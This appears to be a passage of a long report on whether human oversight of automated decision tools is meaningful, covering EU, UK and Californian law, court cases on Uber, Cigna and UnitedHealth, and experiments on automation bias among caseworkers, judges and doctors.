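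Officials using IPIC could reject a recommendation, so they had causal power in Sterz and colleagues' sense, through an option that was real but less attractive. Gaube and colleagues' framework exposes the problem more directly, because effort counts there against the feasibility of intervening. The extra effort can set a ceiling on disagreement. Suppose an official has 420 minutes for 60 cases, and accepting a recommendation takes 5 minutes while rejecting one takes 25. Accepting all sixty takes 300 minutes and each rejection adds 20, so the official can reject at most six. If nine recommendations are wrong, at least three of them go through even if the official spots all nine. (The figures are invented.)

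The Home Office had good grounds to ask for explanations. Written reasons help an agency learn where its tool fails, and they make it harder for a prejudiced official to override the tool at will. Sterz and colleagues expect that a duty to explain will make overseers more attentive, but will also deter some from overriding when they suspect an error and can't justify the suspicion in a report. An agency could keep the benefit and remove most of the deterrent by asking for a sentence of reasons for every decision, or for all rejections and a random sample of acceptances. The manuals are evidence of how the Home Office designed the step, but not of how often officials accepted recommendations they doubted.

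Penalties for overriding a system can also come from outside the software, through targets, appraisals or a manager's irritation. These penalties depend on the employer, so McClune (2026) overgeneralises in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* by claiming that AI systems penalise the person whom the AI Act expects to override them. Gaube and colleagues make the more limited point that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A reviewer can ask for the targets and check whether a caseworker who overrode the system on one file in five could still meet them.

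### Being a required step and overseeing the process

No refusal goes out without Dana's click, but Baum and Laux argue that this doesn't make her an overseer. They compare a human in the loop to a gate, and a human on the loop, who can only step in, to a switch. An older scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, treats the two arrangements as neighbouring levels. At one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless the human vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux instead see a difference in kind.

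A reviewer can tell which arrangement is in place by checking what happens when the person does nothing. For example, she could find a day when a caseworker was ill and nobody covered for them. The caseworker was a gate if the cases were still waiting the next morning, and at most a switch if the letters went out anyway.

For Baum and Laux, human oversight is a more demanding version of the switch. An overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Their definitions imply that an overseer, in that role, is never a necessary link in the ordinary chain of decisions. One person can still be both a gate and an overseer. Marek is a gate because he decides individual cases, and he may also notice that the tool keeps scoring recently dismissed workers too low and get someone to stop it.

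The two roles can conflict because the first gives Marek a reason to keep cases moving and the second may require him to hold them up. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. Baum and Laux suggest having someone outside the daily work look at patterns across cases. Where that isn't possible, the system can show the person checking the output where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

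Most people use these terms more broadly. Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on a patient as an overseer, although she may also be the tool's user. Most departments would likewise call Marek's checking of individual files oversight. The label matters little to a reviewer, but requiring a person's approval is not evidence that the person can refuse it. A switch is not always the better safeguard. If the person stops paying attention, a gate leaves the case undecided, while a switch lets the machine's output through, so the choice should depend on whether delay or error would hurt the applicant more.

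### Five levels at which something can change

Marek can change decisions for only one family at a time. Other people may be able to change the threshold, end the use of the tool or reopen old cases, and each of these powers can exist without the others.

| What can change | Who usually decides in the housing department | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| This output, such as the rank | The caseworker | A letter that the old rank has already triggered |
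| This person's outcome | The caseworker or an appeals officer | The next applicant with the same problem |
| The threshold | The head of benefits, or the vendor | A wrong wage record behind a score |
| The system's continued use | The director | Cases already decided |
| Redress for past cases | The director, with lawyers and the finance office, or a court | The same fault next month |

Suppose the software wrongly refuses 5% of 3,000 applications a month, or 150 families, because it drops attached letters. Five caseworkers share the files equally, so Marek sees about 30 of the 150 and corrects them all. If his four colleagues miss the problem, 120 families a month are still wrongly refused, or 720 in six months, even if Marek makes no mistakes. When the director then stops using the software, she protects future applicants, but the 720 refusals stand until someone with the authority and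 budget reopens them.

Power at a higher level doesn't include power at the lower ones. The director may be unable to open an individual file, and a court that annuls one refusal may leave the threshold unchanged. A change at one level can undo work at another. For example, if the head of benefits raises the threshold from 40 to 50 points to save money, she can add more wrong refusals in a week than the caseworkers can correct in a month.

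Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers that roughly match the first four levels. Real-time overseers change single outputs, people in a systemic layer retrain or redesign the system after watching many cases, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. Someone in one layer can alert another layer to a risk they can't deal with themselves. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The scheme concentrates on preventing future harm and has no separate layer for redress, so a reviewer should also ask who can reopen a closed case, how far back, and who pays.

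The AI Act divides the power to stop a system between the overseer and the deployer. An overseer must be able to interrupt the system, but the deployer has the duty to suspend a risky one, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If Marek presses a stop button and his manager can restart the tool five minutes later, Marek has interrupted it. The manager or the director decides whether the department suspends it.

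### What the laws require of the human

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the AI Act's duty on providers. They must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
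- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A provider could therefore meet its own duty by building a good override button, and the deployer could still fail by assigning oversight to someone without the time or permission to press it.

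Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these articles. Overseers need causal power to override or stop the system, and epistemic access to understand it and interpret its output. They find little about intentions, because the Act regulates what people do. They also criticise Article 14(4) as a loose list that mixes a specific requirement for a stop button with a vague duty to enable understanding, and that names automation bias but not other relevant psychological effects, such as exhaustion.

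The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a video. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, although a false match can be especially harmful in these fields.

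Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on how to read that word. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

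Similarly, under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Ministers can make regulations specifying which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement. Most of the Act's data protection reforms have applied since 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

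The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains what counts as meaningful human involvement in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should be suitably trained, take the relevant data into account, review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The organisation should apply these criteria to every decision and record the human's part in it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. A personnel manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness is the ICO's example of involvement that does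 count.

The guidance is still a draft. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. Courts will have to take the code into account, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. The ICO has reason to think that organisations need the guidance, since its 2026 draft impact assessment refers to evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the regulator's work with more than 30 employers found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight.

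California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and healthcare. The rules don't apply if a person who knows how to interpret and use the output analyses it together with any other relevant information and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise the business must give people a notice, an explanation on request and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules wouldn't cover a city's benefits office because it isn't a business.

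| Condition | AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | EU guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | ICO draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in using the output |
| Time | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Information beyond the output | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A workable alternative | Can decline to use the system | Not named | Not named | Not named |
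| Before the decision takes effect | Not named | Not named | Yes | Implied |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Marek would pass all of these tests, and Dana none. A caseworker who can change any refusal, but who sees only the score and the software's explanation, would probably fail the British and Californian tests and the EU guidelines, but the wording of the AI Act gives his employer more room to argue that he is a proper overseer. No column covers time or penalties, although a regulator or court could treat an unmanageable quota as a lack of "support" or of meaningful involvement. A department that follows the texts closely can therefore still end up with overseers who never disagree with the software.

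A deployer that assigns oversight to someone without authority breaches the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the UK Act and the Californian rules, a decision overseen by such a person instead counts as automated, and the protections for automated decisions apply. This gives the organisation a reason to overstate what the people checking the output do, so the reviewer should ask it for records of individual decisions.

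Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may give stronger protection than Article 22, because a company could satisfy the wording of Article 22 with a perfunctory human check. That is a fair reading of the text alone, but the guidelines and judges have already ruled out token checks.

### Uber, Ola and the "purely symbolic act"

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers in the UK and Portugal against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts because its systems had flagged signs of fraud. The drivers argued that these were automated decisions under Article 22, which would entitle them to know the reasoning. Uber answered that employees in a specialist risk team investigated the signals, and two of them had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

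The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not established their qualifications or knowledge, and the drivers had not spoken with an Uber employee before losing their accounts. Uber was the party that knew what the employees did, and it gave too little detail to show that their involvement mattered, so the court didn't need to find that they were unable to say no.

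Based on the ruling, a reviewer can ask who the two people were, what training they had, what they read besides the fraud signal, and whether the person accused had a chance to answer. She can also ask for cases in which the software flagged someone and the team left the account open. Requiring two people to agree adds little control if both see only the flag.

Other parts of the judgments concerned decisions that no employee made case by case. The court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to match them with passengers and set fares. Ola had to explain its use of a fraud probability score and of earnings profiles that affected which rides it offered drivers. Even if an Uber employee had full authority to restore a driver's account, that authority would not have given her any say in which rides the software offered him afterwards.

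*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a later €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. The *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores supports the same conclusion as the Amsterdam rulings.

### Blame without control

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used her term "moral crumple zone" to describe what can happen to someone in Dana's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

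One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed. It meant only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and they acted on the mistaken belief that the reactor had enough water. Much of the blame fell on them, although the presidential commission that investigated also criticised their training, the procedures and the design of the control room. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power, since they could have added water, but they lacked epistemic access because the panel did not show whether the valve was actually closed.

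Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, Dana is not responsible for a wrongful refusal that she confirmed. The manager who set up her screen very probably meets the standard, but the housing department's file contains Dana's name and not the manager's.

Overseers seem to sense when they lack real power over an outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashes, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had a meaningful choice. The finding covers how overseers see their own part, not whom managers, courts or newspapers would blame. People who feel that an outcome has little to do with them may also watch less carefully for the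 next error.

The idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse every overseer. An overseer who has the documents, the time and the authority, and still approves a refusal that the first payslip contradicts, deserves some of the blame. The reviewer can tell the two situations apart by comparing the department's disciplinary rules with its user permissions. If the rules make the caseworker "fully responsible for every decision" and the permissions give her only one button, the department should either give her the power to refuse or put the name of whoever configured the screen on the letters.

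## How often do people catch and correct the system's mistakes?

Marek has the power to change a refusal, but he may still approve a wrong one because nothing about it looks wrong to him. He may also change a ranking that was right. Researchers have measured both mistakes in experiments, and a few offices, insurers and courts have relevant records. The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers override, varies so much between settings that a reviewer can't apply a figure from one to another. She can still learn from the studies what raises or lowers it.

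### Experiments with risk scores

Many early experiments used the risk scores that some American courts consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen recruited several hundred people online and showed them short profiles of real defendants that included age, charge and criminal record. The participants estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or face a new arrest, and earned more for better estimates. One group also saw a statistical model's estimate, which they could follow, adjust or ignore.

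People who saw the model's estimate made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but less accurate ones than the model alone. They also misjudged both their own accuracy and the model's. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judges' decisions, notes that seeing the estimate reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but had a racially unequal effect on high-risk defendants. Overall, it raised people's estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

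In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The figure doesn't measure how often they initially disagreed with the advice, but it is a reason not to assume that people always defer to a machine.

Participants in these experiments had little or no legal training and no information about a defendant beyond the model's inputs. They could outperform the model only by making better use of the same few facts, which is hard for anyone.

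### When a person and a tool do worse than the tool

Wilson and colleagues cite *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) against the assumption that adding a person always helps. In this review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pairs beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the pairs did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

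Some arithmetic shows how adding a competent person can increase the number of errors. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. A caseworker corrects 40 of those but also changes 60 of the 900 that were right. She has removed 40 errors and added 60, so the department ends up with 120 instead of 100. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of right outputs that the caseworker wrongly changes. If every override of a wrong output produces the right one, she reduces the number of errors only when

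*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If the tool errs 10% of the time and caseworkers correct 40% of its errors, they reduce errors overall only if *f*, the share of right rankings they change, stays below about 4.4%. If the vendor cuts the tool's error rate to 1% and caseworkers still correct 40% of errors, the limit falls to about 0.4%. A caseworker who changes 1% of right rankings would therefore reduce errors with the original tool but add to them with the improved one.

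The pooled results don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that a better model may lead to poorer outcomes, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared each pair of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. In the example, if the caseworker's habits stay the same while the tool's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, the errors that reach applicants fall from 120 to about 72 per 1,000. The department would have done better still by using the more accurate tool without the caseworker's changes. Outcomes get worse only if the caseworker also becomes less attentive or more inclined to interfere, which can happen but needs separate evidence.

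A count of errors also gives every error the same weight. If a caseworker mostly corrects wrongful refusals, and the errors she introduces mostly move a family a few places up the queue, the department may reasonably accept more errors overall.

### Experiments with professionals

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on people whose jobs resemble those the AI Act is concerned with. In the experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, which they could reject. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair.

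The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those who worked with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, although their own biases still affected the outcome. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

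Even careful overseers could have produced these results, because discrimination often shows up only across many cases. A recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable next to her application, so an overseer who sees cases one at a time may have nothing to detect. This gives a reviewer reason to have somebody test the system's recommendations for bias in bulk rather than count on case-by-case oversight to find it.

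Medical experiments can measure detection more directly, because doctors agree in advance on the right answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast X-rays and assign each to a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists saw beside each image a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

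| Radiologist's experience | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the system's suggestions were good, so a hospital that measured accuracy only in those cases would have seen no reason to prefer its senior staff. The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist a bad suggestion, but they still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. The sample was only 27 radiologists, so the exact percentages matter less than how far accuracy fell with bad suggestions.

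The clearest test so far of how people oversee a recent language model was also a medical one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, into two groups. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ordinary reference material and recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the researchers had planted mistakes in three of the other group's six.

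Doctors given clean advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range from about 7 to 21. Reading the advice was optional, and the doctors had been taught to evaluate AI output critically. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped, but it didn't protect them from the flawed advice. OpenAI and its competitors have since released much stronger models, which make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are no easier to notice.

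### What an experiment leaves out

Half of the cases in the flawed group contained a planted mistake. In an office with a good tool, an overseer might see one wrong output a day or one a week, and people are worse at spotting rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a search task resembling baggage screening. People missed the target 7% of the time when half the images contained it, and 30% when only 1% did. Detection rates measured in laboratories may therefore be higher than those in ordinary work.

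The rates at which people catch errors in experiments may also be too low. A participant who is paid a few dollars to judge strangers has less reason to be careful than someone who will have to answer for the decision, and usually can't ask a colleague or make a phone call to check. Experiments are good at isolating causes, since the researchers choose which outputs are wrong and who sees them, but a reviewer can't use them to determine how many errors the caseworkers in a particular city will catch.

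### The call workers who rejected wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how people oversee a tool when their decisions have real consequences. Call workers there answer reports of child abuse and neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, which estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs and displayed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared the workers' decisions when the displayed score was right with their decisions when it was wrong.

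The workers paid attention to the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong than when it was right. This held even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. The result is evidence that overseers can sometimes catch errors in practice, since these were ordinary employees doing their normal work and nobody had planted the errors.

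They had information, experience and authority that Green and Chen's participants lacked. They heard or read the allegation itself, while the tool relied on the county's administrative records. They could also look up the family's history in those records, so a score based on a faulty input could conflict with what they had heard or read. They knew from earlier cases what a serious report sounds like, and they could act on their doubts and consult a supervisor.

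*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) later examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points if the county had followed the tool alone, but it was 9 with the workers making the decisions. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool couldn't take into account.

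Neither study proves that the workers made the right decision about each child. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown without the fault, but a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. A smaller racial gap does not necessarily mean greater accuracy either. It is also easier to notice a fault that contradicts the file than an error that fits everything in it.

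*Man and machine* reports that in one experiment judges who received recommendations from a pretrial risk tool followed them 70% of the time, and that a subset of judges outperform algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, and to react less to striking events in a defendant's past. An average for a whole court or benefits office would hide this difference.

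### Poland's job centres

In 2014 the Polish government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers to 24 questions, and the software calculated the profile. People in the third profile, classed as furthest from the job market, could get very few kinds of help. Clerks could change the result and, according to government figures, did so in 0.58% of cases.

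According to AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, clerks left the profiles alone because they lacked time, feared repercussions from superiors or believed the software was objective. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the 0.58% without knowing how many profiles were wrong. The figure also leaves out any clerk who disagreed with a profile and changed answers until the software produced another one. Still, a score from 24 questions probably misplaced more than one person in 170. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government had put rules into a ministerial regulation that belonged in a statute, and the government abandoned the profiling in 2019.

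### Cigna's PxDx reviews

American health insurers provide the most disputed records of people approving a computer's output, partly because patients have sued. Cigna, one of the largest, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Software checks whether Cigna's policies cover the test or treatment for the diagnosis on the claim. If they don't, it sends the claim to a company doctor, who can sign off a denial.

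In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats the 1.2-second average. If those figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on these reviews in total.

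The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit that patients brought against Cigna in California. The patients allege that doctors rubber-stamped denials in batches after Cigna had promised that physicians would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna answers that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, that its doctors considered the procedure, diagnosis code, policy and other basic information, and that they can and do reverse denials on appeal. It also quotes ProPublica's article, which reported that the process let Cigna cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny".

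The two sides disagree about what the doctor was there to check. Software can check whether a code appears on a list, and a doctor who spends two seconds on that may miss nothing. But no one can tell from a code in two seconds whether this patient needs the test. The word "reviewed" in the record would be accurate in either case, so a reviewer reading such a log should first find out which question the organisation promised a person would consider.

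In March 2025 the judge let the patients continue with claims under federal benefits law and California's law on unfair business practices. The judge dismissed their main claim for benefits, along with several of the original plaintiffs. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides then proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients to ask for class-action status. The court had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate, so the patients' account remains an allegation.

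### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, concerns patients who needed nursing facility care after leaving hospital. They had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient will need. The tool compares each patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

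The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had set employees a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. An employee held to that margin for every patient would have almost no freedom to disagree with the tool. If the goal applied to the average, she could let one patient stay longer by sending another home sooner. NaviHealth told STAT reporters Ross and Herman that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need.

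The suit has narrowed to a claim that UnitedHealth broke its own contracts, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also requires records of how UnitedHealth evaluated and disciplined the employees who recommend care, and of what its internal AI Review Board did about the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or data. The order did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions, which is a question for trial.

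UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group also argues in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, that the court has not certified a class and would be wrong to do so. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may move, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) extended one deadline in September and invited the parties to propose changes to others.

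HEALTH CARE un-covered points out that the "90% error rate" often reported for nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90% figure can't be applied to all denials.

Better figures exist for a related question, how often insurers reverse denials when patients appeal. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, examines requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those it handled. Insurers reversed 97% of the NaviHealth denials that patients appealed. Across all 19 insurers in the review, patients appealed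 18% of denials.

If naviHealth's patients appealed at that average rate, then out of 1,000 requests it would have denied 140, patients would have appealed about 25 of the denials, and the insurers would have reversed about 24. The other 115 denials would have gone untested. The reversals amount to 17% of the denials, and the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 17% to nearly all. Some reversals may reflect documents that a doctor sent only with the appeal. These figures concern admission, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about how long coverage lasts, and the inspector general's summary doesn't mention nH Predict. They do show that the initial checks let many wrong denials through, whether a person or a program was responsible, and that patients and their doctors found the errors that came to light.

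Court files and company records can show that a doctor signed within two seconds or that a clerk changed nothing, but unlike experiments, they can't show what that person would have decided without the software. They also rarely include the right answer for each case. The cases that reach a newspaper or a judge are likely to be among the worst, so they are weak evidence of how common such practices are.

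### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's suggestions. People either act on a wrong prompt or fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulation. An automated aid pointed out events that needed a response but missed some of them. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it had not flagged, while students who had no aid and watched the instruments themselves missed 3%. The second error matters for tools that filter cases, because a caseworker who relies on a list of suspicious applications may stop looking for problems in the rest.

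Accepting a machine's answer isn't always a bias, though. If a tool is right 95% of the time and the overseer has no information that would help her pick out the other 5%, she will be most accurate if she accepts every answer. An employer who wants her to catch errors has to give her information that helps her identify them.

It is hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision in a real office. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this is because many of the decisions overseers check have no known correct outcome. In hiring, for example, the correct outcome depends on the definition of fairness used, and it isn't clear whether the overseer must use the provider's definition. The paper regards expert testimony as the only workable way to prove the bias for now. A reviewer can often avoid this problem by focusing on undisputed errors of fact, such as a dropped letter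 or another person's wage record.

Workload makes the tendency worse. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people watched an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks. They missed many of the failures, particularly when the automation had been consistently reliable. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. The Polish clerks' lack of time and the extra work needed to reject a recommendation from the UK Home Office's IPIC tool also suggest that workload matters. Managers can change workload more quickly than the other causes, by hiring more people or giving each person fewer cases.

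The loss of practice takes longer to appear and to repair. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured it at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

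All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If the drop reflects lost skill, they lost it within months. But the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or a busier schedule could account for part of the difference. The study also measured how well doctors found adenomas without the tool, not how well they noticed its mistakes. The two skills are probably related, since both depend on recognising an adenoma. A housing department could guard against a similar loss by having caseworkers decide some applications each week before they see the ranking.

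### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Green later surveyed 41 policies that let public bodies use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). All of them depend on people being able to do this effectively, which he calls "an uninterrogated assumption" in a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote. He argues that research mostly contradicts it. Officials can then answer any worry about a flawed tool's errors by mentioning the overseer, without fixing the flaw, and the agency can blame the overseer when the tool harms somebody. Green therefore concludes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

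He thinks that before adopting a tool, the agency should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. He would then let the public review both and approve or reject them.

Green's reading of the evidence may be too pessimistic. The call workers in Allegheny County caught errors that nobody had warned them about, and a minority of judges improve on the algorithm. These cases count against a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. They are a weaker objection to his proposal, because an agency with staff like those call workers could produce the evidence he asks for.

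The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price object in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people do more than correct errors. A person can give reasons, take responsibility, slow down a process that moves too fast, or treat the applicant with respect. A family that has lost its housing benefit may well want to speak to someone, even if that person can't make the ranking more accurate. This is a fair reason to keep a caseworker, but a department is misleading people if it keeps her for courtesy and then cites her presence as protection against wrong refusals.

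Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, so the overseer is supposed to be a second line of defence. The critique applies more strongly to Article 22 of the GDPR, which no longer applies once a person is sufficiently involved. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are fallible and proposes safeguards such as collective decisions, limited terms and a duty to justify decisions.

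Most of these replies don't challenge Green's demand for evidence. The dispute is largely over who must supply it and when. The housing department's software wrongly refuses 150 families a month. If its caseworkers caught errors at the rate of the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, 82 of those refusals would still go out. At the rate of the least experienced, 120 would. The compliance officer doesn't know what share of errors the caseworkers catch. Until she does, she should assume that all 150 wrong refusals will reach families when she decides whether the tool is acceptable.

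## How can a reviewer test human oversight in one deployment?

The compliance officer can replace that assumption with an estimate, because her department already has the case files, logs and staff she needs. She has to find out how many outputs are wrong, how many of those the overseers correct, and whether the corrections last. The rate at which staff override the system is the easiest figure to get, but it is the least informative on its own.

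### Three rates

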